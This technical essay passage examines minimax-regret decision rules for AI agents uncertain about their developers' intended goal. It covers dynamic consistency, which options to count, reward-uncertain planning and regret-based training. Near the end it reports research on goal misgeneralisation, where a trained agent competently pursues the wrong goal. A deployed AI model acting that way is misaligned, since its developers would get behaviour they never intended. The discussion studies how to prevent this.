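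An agent that hedges between goals it has learned from people's comparisons needs a reference of this kind. The algorithm in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) learns rewards from people's choices between pairs of trajectories and then plans cautiously. It subtracts the value of a reference policy because the comparisons provide information only about differences in reward.

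Supporters of a fixed standard can also reply that ordinary minimax regret has zero points too, which depend on whatever happens to be on the menu. If the developers state a standard in advance, other people can examine it and object. The do-nothing standard, for example, treats scores of 1 for documents and 1.5 for speed as equally acceptable starting points. The developers can consider whether they agree with that before the agent considers any plans.

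They can also test different standards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points in simulation: the robot's initial state, the average features of its behaviour in training, and the smoothed best reward. The training average worked best. They thought this was because the test environment resembled the training one, so the robot could usually find a similar route. They expected the best reference point to depend on the situation.

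They could run their test because they knew the true reward and could count how often the robot entered the lava. The archive's developers can check whether a standard leads to plans they like, but they may not have decided how to compare a larger archive with a faster one. In that case, publishing the benchmarks would show others what the developers had assumed without giving them a reason to accept it.

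## Whether choices stay consistent as options disappear or arrive

An agent that carries out a task in steps gives up some options along the way. If it measures regret only against the options that remain, losing an option can change how it ranks the others, and it may abandon its plan.

Hayashi shows this by spreading the choice between f, g and h over two periods. In period 0, the archive agent decides whether to throw out the rarely read material. If it does, it has chosen h. If it keeps the material, it chooses between f and g in period 1, having learned nothing new in between.

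In period 0, all three options are on the menu, so the agent intends to carry out f. It therefore keeps the material and gives up h. In period 1, only f and g remain, so the agent picks g, which was its second choice in period 0, even though it could still carry out f.

A dynamically consistent agent would not do this. To test for consistency, Hayashi asks what the agent would choose at each point if it had to settle all its future choices then. The agent is consistent if its answers agree. The question has to be hypothetical because an agent that really settled everything in period 0 would have nothing left to decide in period 1.

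### Selling a stock

Hayashi's second example adds new information. An investor holds a stock and can sell it now, after one period or after two. In the first period, the price rises by 5 or falls by 7. In the second, it rises by 14 or falls by 4 if it rose in the first, and rises by 11 or falls by 9 if it fell. Selling now counts as a gain of 0.

| Plan | Rise, rise | Rise, fall | Fall, rise | Fall, fall | Largest regret |
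|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold to the end | 19 | 1 | 4 | −16 | 16 |
| Hold, but sell after a first fall | 19 | 1 | −7 | −7 | 11 |
| Hold, but sell after a first rise | 5 | 5 | 4 | −16 | 16 |
| Sell after one period | 5 | 5 | −7 | −7 | 14 |
| Sell now | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |

The investor plans to hold the stock and sell it if the price falls. If the price does fall, holding leads to 4 or −16, and selling gives −7. The largest regret, measured against these two options alone, is 9 for holding and 11 for selling, so the investor holds.

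The fall in price has ruled out two of the four cases and removed the chance to sell at the original price. Losing that option causes the reversal. If the investor still counted it, the benchmark for two falls in a row would be 0 instead of −7. The largest regrets would then be 16 for holding and 11 for selling, and the investor would sell as planned.

Randomising does not remove the inconsistency. Under the best initial lottery, the investor sells at once with a probability of about 34%. If the investor holds and the price falls, the lottery's probability of selling is then about 70%. But if the investor recalculates after the fall, using only the two remaining options, the probability is 45%.

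### Why full consistency requires menu independence

Hayashi proves that no menu-dependent rule can avoid these reversals if the agent counts only its present options. Full dynamic consistency requires the agent to satisfy IIA at every point after the first.

The proof compares two problems. Suppose that in period 1 the agent would choose f from f, g and h, but not from f and g alone. In the first problem, the agent keeps all three options until period 1 and then chooses f, so consistency requires it to favour f in period 0 too. In the second problem, it must decide in period 0 whether to keep f and g or take h. The same three outcomes are available, so it must still favour f in period 0. To get f, it must keep f and g, but in period 1 it will not choose f from that pair. The agent therefore cannot be consistent in both problems.

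The argument assumes that the agent's choice from f and g is the same whether or not it once had h. If the choice could depend on that history, the agent could pick f in the second problem and keep to its plan. Hayashi acknowledges that dropping the assumption might restore consistency, but does not pursue the possibility. The economist Peter Hammond had already proved a version for choices without uncertainty, and Chernoff's 1954 article used the same reasoning to motivate the condition now named after him.

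Hayashi proves a stronger result for agents that minimise some function of their regrets. From period 1 onwards, a fully consistent agent must maximise expected value, using one set of probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule. In period 0, it can still be averse to regret about the first piece of news. If period 1 brings no news, it must maximise expected value from the start. In that case, the archive agent would need the probabilities it was hedging to avoid.

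### Keeping forgone options in the comparison set

Halpern and Leung reject the assumption that only present options count, and let the agent go on measuring regret against forgone ones.

Their main example is a student with an exam in two days. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. Suppose the first day of play is worth 4 to her and the second is worth 3. If the exam is hard, she gains a bonus of 9 by studying on both days and loses 5 by never studying. If it is easy, studying makes no difference.

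| Plan | Value (hard, easy) | Largest regret on day one | Day two, remaining plans only | Day two, all three plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 9, 0 | 7 | | |
| Play, then study | 4, 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Play both days | 2, 7 | 7 | 2 | 7 |

On day one, she decides to play and then study. On day two, she can no longer study on both days, so the benchmark for a hard exam falls from 9 to 4. Her regret from playing again if the exam is hard therefore falls by 5 points, and she plays again. If she still includes the plan of studying on both days in the comparison, the benchmark stays at 9 and she studies as planned.

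Halpern and Leung use this example to explain procrastination, and consider her behaviour arguably more rational when she counts the forgone plan. But the example does not show that she ought to study on day two. Playing and then studying beats playing on both days only if the chance of a hard exam is above 60%, and beats studying on both days only if the chance is below about 44%, so no single probability makes it the best of the three plans. A critic could say that her mistake was the plan she made on day one. The stock example avoids this objection, because selling only after a fall is the best plan for an investor who thinks a first rise is likely and a recovery after a fall is unlikely.

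Proposition 3.3 in Halpern and Leung's paper generalises the student's case. If the comparison set never changes and the agent learns nothing, an agent that minimises regret never reverses its preferences. Write $M_t$ for the feasible set at time $t$, and $c_C(M_t)$ for the options the rule permits from it when the comparison set is $C$. Then, as the agent's options shrink:

$$\text{if } a \in c_C(M_t) \text{ and } a \in M_{t+1} \subseteq M_t, \text{ then } a \in c_C(M_{t+1})$$

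This is IIA applied over time, and it holds because the benchmarks are constant.

They also show that an agent that ignores forgone options cannot always keep to its plans. Suppose two agents can each take an exit or continue. If they continue, they choose between j, worth (1, 2), and k, worth (2.1, 1). The first agent's exit is worth (3, 0) and the second's is worth (0, 3). At the start, the first agent's largest regrets are 2 for j, 1 for k and 2 for the exit, so it plans to continue and pick k. The second agent's are 1.1 for j, 2 for k and 2.1 for the exit, so it plans to continue and pick j. Once both have continued, they have the same two options. If they ignore the exits, they must choose alike, so one of them will break its plan.

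Counting forgone options can also change how long an agent searches. In the secretary problem, an employer sees applicants one at a time and must accept or reject each immediately. In an earlier version of their paper, Halpern and Leung found that an employer who minimises regret and counts rejected applicants stops sooner than one who minimises regret without counting them. Both stop sooner than an employer who maximises expected utility.

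### When the agent learns something

Even with a constant comparison set, an agent can still reverse its choice after learning something. Halpern and Leung show this with a second version of the exam, which can be short or long as well as hard or easy. The student considers two hypotheses. The first, with weight 1, is that the exam is hard and short. The second, with weight 0.6, is that the other three combinations are equally likely. To judge a plan, she multiplies its expected regret under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's weight and takes the larger result. Studying on both days is too unattractive to matter.

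| Regret of each plan | Hard, short | Hard, long | Easy, short | Easy, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play, then study | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Play both days | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Before she learns anything, playing and then studying scores 1 under both hypotheses. Playing on both days scores 0 under the first and 1.2 under the second. She therefore plans to study tomorrow.

After day one, she learns whether the exam is hard or easy and adjusts each hypothesis's weight by how likely that result was under it. If the exam is hard, that result was certain under the first hypothesis and had a one-third chance under the second, so the weights become 1 and 0.2. Studying scores 1 and playing scores 0.6, so she plays. If the exam is easy, only the second hypothesis remains possible, and short and long are equally likely. Studying scores 2.5 and playing scores 1.5, so she plays again. She will break her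 plan whatever she learns, even though the comparison set has not changed.

Before the news, studying could turn out badly in two ways, one under each hypothesis, so she counts only the larger regret. Playing could also turn out badly in two ways, but both fall under the second hypothesis, so she adds their regrets together. After the news, each plan can go wrong in only one way, and playing looks better whichever news she gets.

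A condition called rectangularity prevents this kind of reversal. Suppose we build a hypothesis by taking the odds of the news from one hypothesis in the agent's set and the account of what follows each piece of news from any hypothesis in the set. Rectangularity requires every hypothesis built this way to be in the set too. The student's set fails because it contains no hypothesis on which the exam is probably easy but certain to be short if hard. The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced the condition for a version of maximin that uses several probability distributions, and Halpern and Leung extend it to weighted hypotheses. Their version also requires every piece of news to carry some weight in the initial evaluation. The comparison set must still stay constant, because rectangularity concerns only the agent's beliefs.

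Learning is less of a problem for an agent that uses plain minimax regret. Suppose its comparison set stays constant and it learns something that rules out one of its candidate goals. If it now prefers a different continuation, that continuation has a lower maximum regret under the remaining goals. The agent could have planned from the start to switch to this continuation if it learned this, and that plan's maximum regret would have been no higher than the original plan's. The agent therefore abandons a plan only for another that it had already ranked as equally good.

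A change of choice after learning something is not necessarily a reversal, because a good plan can depend on what the agent learns. Halpern and Leung suppose that the delivery robot, which planned to check for broken cupcakes, learns that the first 100 of its 1,000 cupcakes are intact. The chance of this is 90% if one cupcake is broken, but only about 35% if ten are. The weight on ten broken cupcakes therefore falls to about 0.39, which lowers the largest weighted regret of continuing from 10,000 to about 3,900. Checking still has a regret of 4,999 if only one cupcake is broken, so the robot continues without checking.

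### Planning by backward induction

An agent that expects to change its mind can account for this by backward induction. It first works out what it would choose at the last step, then takes that choice as given when it considers the step before, and continues back to the present.

In period 0, the archive agent can predict that it would choose g from f and g, so it is really choosing between g and h. It prefers g, so it keeps f and g open and later carries out g. It no longer makes a plan it will break, but it still cannot get f, the outcome it ranks highest in period 0. The investor does no better. They foresee that they would hold on after a fall, so they compare holding to the end with selling now. The largest regret is 16 for holding and 19 for selling, so they hold, and could lose 16, whereas the original plan limited the loss to 7.

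Backward induction can also make the agent give up value to restrict its own options. Suppose that in period 0 it can lock in f by giving up 0.5 under each goal, which leaves f worth (1.5, 1.5). The largest regrets are 3.5 for locking in f, 4 for keeping f and g open, and 5 for taking h, so the agent locks in f. If it had kept to its original plan, it would have had f at its full value of (2, 2).

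The student in the first exam example can predict that she would play again on day two, so on day one she is choosing between studying on both days and playing on both days, which both have a maximum regret of 7. If the penalty for never studying were 5.5 instead of 5, she would start studying on day one, because she could not rely on herself to study on day two.

A student who plans this way may even avoid free information. In the second exam example, she knows she will play tomorrow if she finds out how hard the exam is. Today, she gives playing again a score of 1.2 and studying tomorrow a score of 1, so she would rather not find out. Halpern and Leung mention this aversion to information as a known drawback of planning around one's future preferences.

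Backward induction also raises the question of whether the comparison set should include unachievable plans, which the agent could physically carry out but knows it will abandon, such as f in the two-period problem. The agent can include or exclude forgone options and unachievable plans independently, which gives four possible comparison sets. Hayashi excludes both. Including unachievable plans would not change the choices in the archive and stock examples, but it could change choices in other problems if such a plan raised a benchmark.

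An agent that counts forgone options also needs a view of what would have happened if it had chosen them. Krähmer and Stone (2005), in *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, treat this as a game between the agent and the selves it could have been, in which the agent has to guess how those selves would have behaved. They find that regret can make an agent too cautious or lead it to try to make up for missed opportunities.

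### Statistical rules that look wrong once the data arrive

Lim and Park study a related problem in statistics. Before seeing the data, a researcher chooses a rule for turning data into decisions, and may find the rule's decision hard to accept afterwards. Lim and Park examine two rules that minimise the largest regret.

The first rule chooses between two treatments after a trial that assigns patients by coin toss. It adds the number of successes with the new treatment to the number of failures with the old one, and recommends the new treatment if the total is more than half of all patients. Suppose 1,000 patients happen to get the old treatment and 550 of them recover, while 100 get the new one and 99 recover. The total is 450 + 99 = 549 out of 1,100, just under half, so the rule recommends the old treatment. Few doctors would agree, since 99% of patients recovered with the new treatment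 and 55% with the old one.

Such a lopsided split is extremely unlikely with a fair coin, but Lim and Park also find milder disagreements in real data. In one experiment, researchers told half of 500 Saudi men how many other men supported women working outside the home, and recorded whether the men signed their wives up for a job-matching service. In 18 subgroups, minimax regret recommends withholding the information while a standard test favours providing it. In 16 of these, the test favours providing it only at the looser 10% level. The subgroups overlap and come from a search through many, so they are weak evidence that the information helped those men, but they show that the two methods can disagree in trials with only moderately uneven groups.

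The second rule uses two studies to decide whether to adopt a policy. One study is closer to the target population than the other, and under certain conditions minimax regret gives no weight to the other study. In Lim and Park's example, the closer study finds an effect of −0.05 and the other finds an effect of 5, both with a standard error of 1. The true effect in the target population is within 1 of the true effect in the closer study and within 2 of the true effect in the other. The rule rejects the policy, even though a cautious estimate from the other study puts the benefit above 1.

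Lim and Park work out what beliefs would justify these decisions by using the game in which Nature picks probabilities to maximise expected regret. Nature's choice is called the least favourable prior, and updating it on the data always supports the rule's decision. In the treatment example, every such prior puts all its probability on the two recovery rates differing by about 2.3 percentage points. The trial found a difference of 44 points, with a standard error of about 2, so the belief needed to justify the decision is not credible.

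A least favourable prior also depends on the available options, because those options set the benchmarks. If the archive agent can randomise between f and g, this prior gives goal 1 a probability of one third. Adding h raises the probability to four ninths. The agent has learned nothing from the new plan about what its developers meant, so these probabilities cannot represent its beliefs about the instruction.

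Lim and Park propose a version of minimax regret that stays consistent when data arrive. Write $z$ for the data, $\delta(z)$ for the action the agent takes after seeing them, and $M_z$ for the actions then available. The agent chooses $\delta$ to achieve:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mu}\Bigl[\,\max_{\pi \in Q_z} \; \mathbb{E}_{i \sim \pi}\bigl[B_i(M_z) - u_i(\delta(z))\bigr]\Bigr]$$

Here $\mu$ is a single probability distribution over the data $z$ the agent might see, and $Q_z$ is the set of distributions over states that it would consider after seeing $z$. The agent minimises its largest expected regret separately for each possible $z$, then averages over $z$ using $\mu$, so its initial plan agrees with what it will want later. It needs probabilities for the possible data but not for the states. If the researcher bases $Q_z$ on an ordinary confidence interval, the method recommends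 whichever treatment had the higher recovery rate.

This removes inconsistency caused by data but not by changing options. The archive agent sees no data between the two periods, so the method reduces to minimizing the largest expected regret on the current menu. The agent would still plan f and then pick g.

### Options that arrive

In Hayashi's model, options can only disappear, and Halpern and Leung define forgone options as plans that were available at the start. Many agents also gain options as they work. Suppose the archive agent starts with f and g, option h becomes possible during a temporary sale of storage hardware, and then the sale ends.

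| Options the agent counts | Before the sale | During the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those available now | g | f | g |
| All it has ever had | g | f | f |
| Those it started with | g | g | g |

After the sale, all three agents have the same two options, but the second picks f because h was once available, so anyone predicting its choice has to know which options it had before.

The first agent chooses based only on the present, but it can lose value by switching back and forth. If every change of plan reduces value by 0.1 under each goal, and the agent switches from g to f during the sale and back afterwards, it ends up with g worth (3.8, 0.8) instead of (4, 1). It would lose the same amount again at the next sale. This is a version of the money pump that needs no supplier who charges fees for swaps.

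An agent that measures regret against every option it has ever had switches only once, because h has already raised the benchmark for goal 2 and h's return makes no difference. But the agent can still suffer such losses. Suppose it later finds a plan worth 8 under goal 1 and −5 under goal 2. The benchmarks become 8 and 5, the largest regrets are about 6 for f and 4 for g, and the agent goes back to g. Each further reversal requires an option that is better under some goal than anything the agent has seen.

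The agent could instead allow for the sale from the beginning. It would then consider four cases, since either goal may be right and the sale may or may not happen. Choosing g if there is no sale and f if there is one has a largest regret of 3, as does always choosing f. Always choosing g has a largest regret of 4. Switching to f during the sale can therefore be part of the original plan, but this works only for options the agent can foresee.

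### What would settle the dispute

Hayashi's theorem shows that an agent's choices cannot be both menu-dependent and fully consistent if the agent considers only its present options. Critics of minimax regret give up menu dependence, its defenders can give up full consistency, and supporters of a fixed comparison set give up the restriction to present options. The theorem does not establish which of these three is least important.

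One way to decide is to look for losses that are bad under every candidate goal. Giving up 0.5 to lock in f is such a loss, and so is giving up value twice to return to g. An agent that measures regret only against its present options incurs both. Moving from f to g is not such a loss, because g is better under goal 1. If the comparison set stays constant and no new information arrives, an agent's score falls whenever an outcome gets worse under every goal. The agent changes plans only to raise that score, so it cannot end up with a worse version of a plan it already had.

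This is a good argument for a constant comparison set over one that changes with the menu. It is not a reason to prefer regret to maximin or a weighted average, because agents using those rules avoid the same losses. It also leaves open whether h should still count once it is no longer available. Consequentialists will object if two agents with identical prospects choose differently, but someone who wants the agent to carry out the plan its developers approved may accept the difference.

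How much the dispute matters in practice depends on how often agents gain or lose options that set a benchmark. Hayashi built examples to produce reversals, as did Halpern and Leung, so their examples don't show how often this happens. Developers could run two versions of an agent on the same tasks, one with a constant comparison set and one that uses the current menu. They could then count how often each version ends up with a result that is worse under every candidate goal than another it could have had.

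## Which options an AI agent should count

A constant comparison set stops an agent from paying to undo its own decisions, but someone has to choose what goes in it. Decision theory usually takes the list of options as given, whereas an AI agent has to draw up the list itself. "Its options" can mean at least three things.

### Three meanings of an agent's menu

In the narrowest sense, an agent's options are the plans it has thought of. Its feasible set is larger and contains every plan it could carry out with its present tools and permissions, including those it has not thought of. The set of all policies its environment allows is larger still. A policy is a rule for what to do in every situation, and it may begin with getting a new tool or asking for a permission.

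Suppose the archive agent has thought of f and g. It could also carry out h with its present tools. A fourth plan, k, is to import another library's collection in bulk, which the agent would need permission to do. Plan k is worth 7 under goal 1 and 0 under goal 2.

| Options the agent counts | Benchmarks (goal 1, goal 2) | Largest regret of f | Largest regret of g | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
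| Those it has thought of (f, g) | 4, 2 | 2 | 1 | g |
| Those it could carry out now (f, g, h) | 4, 5 | 3 | 4 | f |
| All that the environment allows (f, g, h, k) | 7, 5 | 5 | 4 | g |

If the agent counts policies that begin with a request, the chance of getting permission can affect its choice. Suppose it could ask to carry out k and fall back on g if the developers refuse. If they agree with probability $p$, asking is worth $4 + 3p$ under goal 1 and $1 - p$ under goal 2. The benchmark for goal 1 rises to $4 + 3p$, so f's largest regret becomes the larger of 3 and $2 + 3p$, while g's stays at 4. The agent picks f when $p$ is below two thirds and g when it is above. It never asks, because the largest regret of asking is $4 + p$, which is higher than g's.

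If the agent counts only the plans it has thought of, its benchmarks depend on how long it searched, which has nothing to do with what the developers meant. Counting all policies avoids this problem, and Marklund and colleagues note that theoretical work often measures performance against the best policy. But the set of all policies includes plans the developers have forbidden. Few people would want Chernoff's statistician to keep measuring regret against a strategy after learning that it was illegal.

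The feasible set is easier to defend because it contains what the agent could properly have done instead. But the agent still has to find the plans in it, and the set changes whenever the agent's tools or permissions change.

### Finding options one at a time

Suppose the developers have now approved all four plans, but the agent has to discover them by thinking. It starts with f and g, then finds h, then k.

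| Plans found so far | Largest regrets, in the same order | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| f, g | 2, 1 | g |
| f, g, h | 3, 4, 5 | f |
| f, g, h, k | 5, 4, 8, 5 | g |

The agent never chooses h or k, but finding them makes it switch from g to f and back again. Finding h raises the benchmark for goal 2, which favours f, and finding k then raises the benchmark for goal 1, which favours g.

The order of discovery also matters if the agent stops after three plans. If it finds k before h, the largest regrets are 5 for f, 3 for g and 2 for k, so it picks k. If it finds h third instead, it picks f. An agent that finds all four plans picks g in either case.

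An agent using maximin, by contrast, picks f at every stage. An agent that maximizes the equally weighted average picks g until it finds k, which averages 3.5, and then picks k.

A plan that the developers paid for is evidence about the goal, but one that the agent finds by thinking is not, because the agent could have carried it out all along.

A new tool has the same effect as a discovery. If an agent can choose f, g or h and then receives software that makes k possible, it switches its choice from f to g, even though it doesn't use the software.

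Withdrawing a permission can also change which plan the agent chooses. Suppose the agent has all four plans and has chosen g, and the developers then forbid it to throw out documents in order to rule out h, a drastic plan. The agent was not going to use h, but removing it lowers the benchmark for goal 2 from 5 to 2, and the agent switches from g to k, which it had previously rejected. Keeping h in the comparison set as a forgone option would prevent the switch.

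The ban may also be evidence that the developers care about keeping documents, but the agent would make the same switch if a hardware fault had removed h.

### How much harm an incomplete search does

An agent that has missed some options underestimates its benchmarks. We can limit the harm this does without knowing which options it has missed.

Let $B_i$ be the true benchmark for goal $i$, and let $\hat B_i$ be the highest value among the options found so far. Missing options can make $\hat B_i$ too low but never too high. Suppose no benchmark is too low by more than $e$. The true largest regret of option $a$ and the agent's estimate of it are:

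$$R(a) = \max_i \bigl[B_i - u_i(a)\bigr], \qquad \hat R(a) = \max_i \bigl[\hat B_i - u_i(a)\bigr]$$

Raising every benchmark by at most $e$ raises the largest regret by at most $e$, so for every option:

$$\hat R(a) \le R(a) \le \hat R(a) + e$$

Let $\hat a$ be the option the agent picks, and let $a^*$ be the option it would pick, from those it has considered, if it knew the true benchmarks. Since $\hat a$ has the smallest estimated regret:

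$$R(\hat a) \le \hat R(\hat a) + e \le \hat R(a^*) + e \le R(a^*) + e$$

The agent may therefore pick the wrong option, but that option's largest regret is at most $e$ above the smallest the agent could have had. When the agent has found f, g and h but not k, its benchmark for goal 1 is 4 instead of 7, so $e$ is 3. It picks f, whose true largest regret is 5. That is 1 point more than g's, well within the limit of 3.

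The harm can be nearly as large as $e$. Suppose the agent has found only f and a version of g worth 0.01 under goal 2. The estimated largest regrets are 2 for f and 1.99 for g, so it picks g. If the true benchmark for goal 2 is 4 instead of 2, the largest regret is still 2 for f but 3.99 for g. An error of 2 in the benchmark has therefore led the agent to pick an option whose largest regret is 1.99 higher than f's.

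We can tighten this limit, because an error that is the same for every goal leaves the order of the options unchanged. If every benchmark is too low by at least $d$ and at most $e$, then:

$$R(\hat a) \le R(a^*) + (e - d)$$

This explains why the agent's first choice in the search was the same as its last. With only f and g, its benchmarks were 4 and 2 instead of 7 and 5. Both were too low by 3, so $e - d$ was zero and g was the right choice. Finding h corrected the benchmark for goal 2 but left the one for goal 1 too low, so the agent chose worse even though it knew more about its options.

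### Searching under each goal separately

The agent should therefore search separately for the best option under each candidate goal, as if that goal were certainly right. Here the best options are k for goal 1 and h for goal 2, which set the benchmarks at 7 and 5. If both searches succeed, no option found later can raise a benchmark, so by INA none can change the order of the plans already found. A later option can still replace the current choice, but only if its maximum regret is smaller.

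If the agent can't finish both searches, it should try to leave the two benchmarks about equally far from their true values. Spending all its time on the goal that is easier to plan for could make its choice worse, as finding h did. The agent can only estimate these distances, for example from how much each benchmark rose in the latest part of the search.

These searches find the benchmarks, but the plans they return may be poor hedges. If the agent chose only between h and k, it would pick k, which has a largest regret of 5. Option g has a largest regret of 4, and a plan worth 3.5 under goal 1 and 2.5 under goal 2 would have a largest regret of 3.5. A search for the best plan under either goal would not return that compromise, so the agent also needs to look for plans that do fairly well under both. It can do this last, because compromises don't raise the benchmarks.

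The main drawback is that the agent must solve a complete planning problem for every candidate goal and also search for compromises. With ten readings of its instruction, it would have to solve ten such problems before it could compute any plan's true regret. An agent that maximized a weighted average of the utility functions would have to solve only one, because that average is itself a utility function. Maximin doesn't require the best result for each goal as a benchmark either. An agent using minimax regret doesn't have to assign probabilities to its goals, but it has to do more planning.

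### Planning with uncertain rewards

Computer scientists have worked on this calculation since at least 2009, using Markov decision processes. These are models in which each action moves the agent from one state to another with known probabilities and earns a reward. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009) considers a user who cannot state exact rewards. The planner knows only that the true reward function lies in some set $\mathcal R$, and it measures regret against the best of all policies in the model.

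They describe a policy by a list $x$ of how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less. Multiplying these frequencies by the rewards $r$ and adding up gives the policy's value, $r \cdot x$. The planner then solves:

$$\min_x \; \max_{r \in \mathcal R} \; \max_y \; \bigl(r \cdot y - r \cdot x\bigr)$$

Here $y$ is the rival policy that sets the benchmark for reward $r$. Because value is linear in the reward, only the most extreme rewards in $\mathcal R$ matter for maximum regret. The best policy for a blend of two rewards cannot do better than the same blend of their separate benchmarks, so a policy's regret under the blend never exceeds the larger of its regrets under the two rewards. For the archive agent, adding a third reading that averaged goals 1 and 2 would not change any policy's maximum regret.

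There can still be far too many extreme rewards to list. Regan and Boutilier's random test problems had ten states and five actions, so there were 50 unknown rewards. If each has an upper and a lower limit, there are $2^{50}$ extreme combinations, or more than a thousand trillion.

Their planner finds rivals one at a time instead of listing them all. It starts with a few rewards, each paired with its best policy, and finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret against those pairs. It then searches for the reward and rival that would give this policy the most regret. If that regret is larger than the policy's maximum over the current pairs, the planner adds the new pair and repeats the process. Otherwise it stops, and the answer is exact. An archive agent working this way would not stop at f after finding h, because it would search for the rival that gave f the most regret and find k.

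Regan and Boutilier also used minimax regret to decide what to ask the user. The planner asked whether a particular reward was at least some amount, choosing rewards that were uncertain and important to its current policy or to the rival. On 20 random problems, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward, while about two thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. In a second test, which allocated computing resources between two servers, it asked about 12% of the 900 rewards, compared with 68% when maximin guided the questions.

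The planner can safely skip these questions only if the available policies stay the same. A reward that didn't affect the choice between the old policies may affect the choice between new ones, and the planner never asked about it. Learning the weights, as in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, avoids this problem. It also means learning about trade-offs that may never matter, but this might be worthwhile for an agent that expects new tools.

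### What the benchmarks cost to compute

In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier (2010) computed the rival policies in advance. Only policies that are best under at least one possible reward can set a benchmark. They call these policies "nondominated", which is narrower than the usual meaning. Plan f is nondominated in the usual sense because no other plan dominates it, but not in theirs, because it isn't the best under either goal. The count of nondominated policies depended mostly on how many separate numbers made up the reward. The averages below come from random problems with 64 states.

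| Numbers that make up the reward | Policies best under some reward | Time to find them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Larger environments added far fewer policies. With a simple reward, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average number of policies from about 3 to 11. The heavy computation comes from having many independent ways for the goal to be uncertain.

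An incomplete list was often good enough. In problems with 256 states, the error in the computed minimax regret fell below 2% once the list included 500 policies. Regan and Boutilier also prove that if the list underestimates each benchmark by at most $e$, the chosen policy's largest regret is within $2e$ of the minimum. The earlier argument reduces this bound to $e$, because omitting a policy can never raise a benchmark.

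With Regan and Boutilier's 2010 method, the planner could not know how large $e$ was. They solved this in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011) by always finding the reward for which the current list underestimated the benchmark most, and adding the best policy for that reward to the list. The planner then knows that no benchmark is off by more than that largest underestimate. They tested the method on a system that prompts people with dementia through everyday tasks such as washing their hands, with a caregiver answering questions about the rewards.

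To finish each computation within a second, the planner kept fewer than 5% of the relevant policies. With a fixed list, the guaranteed limit on regret stopped improving after roughly 40 questions, at about 18% of its initial level. When the list could change, the planner used the ten seconds it allowed for each reply to drop policies that the answers had ruled out as rivals and add more useful ones. It found the optimal policy after about 60 questions. An agent with limited time therefore benefits from revising its list as it learns about the goal.

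Finding the benchmarks may be easier than minimizing regret against them. In a recent successor, *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) consider a finite set of models that can differ in their rewards and in the effects of actions. Finding the best policy for any one model takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows manageably with the size of the model. Finding the policy with the smallest maximum regret across all the models is NP-hard, so no known method does it in polynomial time.

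Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to find true-or-false choices that satisfy every condition on a list. Each condition becomes a model in which a policy earns 1 if its choices satisfy that condition. Any one condition is easy to satisfy, so every benchmark is obviously 1. A policy with no regret in any model therefore solves the whole puzzle.

Despite this result, goal hedging is sometimes tractable. The models in the proof differ in what actions do, and Lutz and colleagues do not let policies randomise. The archive agent's plans, by contrast, have the same effects whichever reading of the instruction is right. If the instruction has only a few readings and the agent can randomise, Regan and Boutilier's formulation reduces to one ordinary planning problem per reading, followed by a linear program, which computers solve efficiently.

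Lutz and colleagues also tested a shortcut that finds the best policy for each model, then uses the one whose largest regret is smallest. This is like choosing between h and k without looking for a compromise. On 13 test problems, the shortcut matched their search method on five and resulted in more regret on the other eight. In a simulated taxi problem, the largest regret was 21.3 with the shortcut and 12.5 with their method, so it can be worth looking for compromises.

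Their main proposal is to prepare several policies and choose between them once the right model is known. Going from one policy to two reduced regret the most, and in two of the six types of problem it eliminated regret. The archive agent could similarly prepare one plan for each reading and ask the developers which they meant before it starts. That would remove the need to hedge, but only if the developers can answer.

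### Training an agent against regret

All these planners have a model small enough to solve. But when researchers train an agent by trial and error, they usually don't know the best achievable result and have to estimate it. The most relevant experiment concerns goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. The main example in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead.

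Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises the average result over a fixed mix of mazes. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes in which the two goals require different behaviour, and suppose training finds some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, that policy may pursue the wrong goal everywhere. For example, if the goals require different behaviour in 1% of the mazes, a mouse that fails in all of those loses at most 0.01 on average. Such mazes may be common after training. If their share is then $\beta$, and pursuing the wrong goal can lower the result by more than $C$ in each, the policy can fall short of the best result by more than $\beta C$.

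The second theorem concerns training that minimises the largest expected regret over all possible mixes of mazes. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best result on every mix, including those it meets after training. The proof relies on the policy being able to see which maze it is in. A policy could therefore act optimally in every maze, so the minimum is zero, and any policy within $\varepsilon$ of it has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mix.

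In this study, the uncertainty is about which environment the agent will face. The training reward is known, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it favours the intended goal even in the rare mazes. An agent hedging between candidate goals has no such reward, so the study is only indirectly relevant to its choice of comparison set.

The guarantee would also be weaker for such an agent. The archive agent cannot see which reading is right, so no plan has zero regret under both. With f, g and h available, the minimax regret is 3. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to policies that cannot see everything relevant, measuring regret against the best policy with the same restriction. The limit on the shortfall then grows by the minimax regret over all mixes minus the smallest regret possible on the mix the agent actually meets. In the archive example, if goal 1 is right, this difference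 is 3 points, so the theorem allows a shortfall of up to $3 + \varepsilon$.

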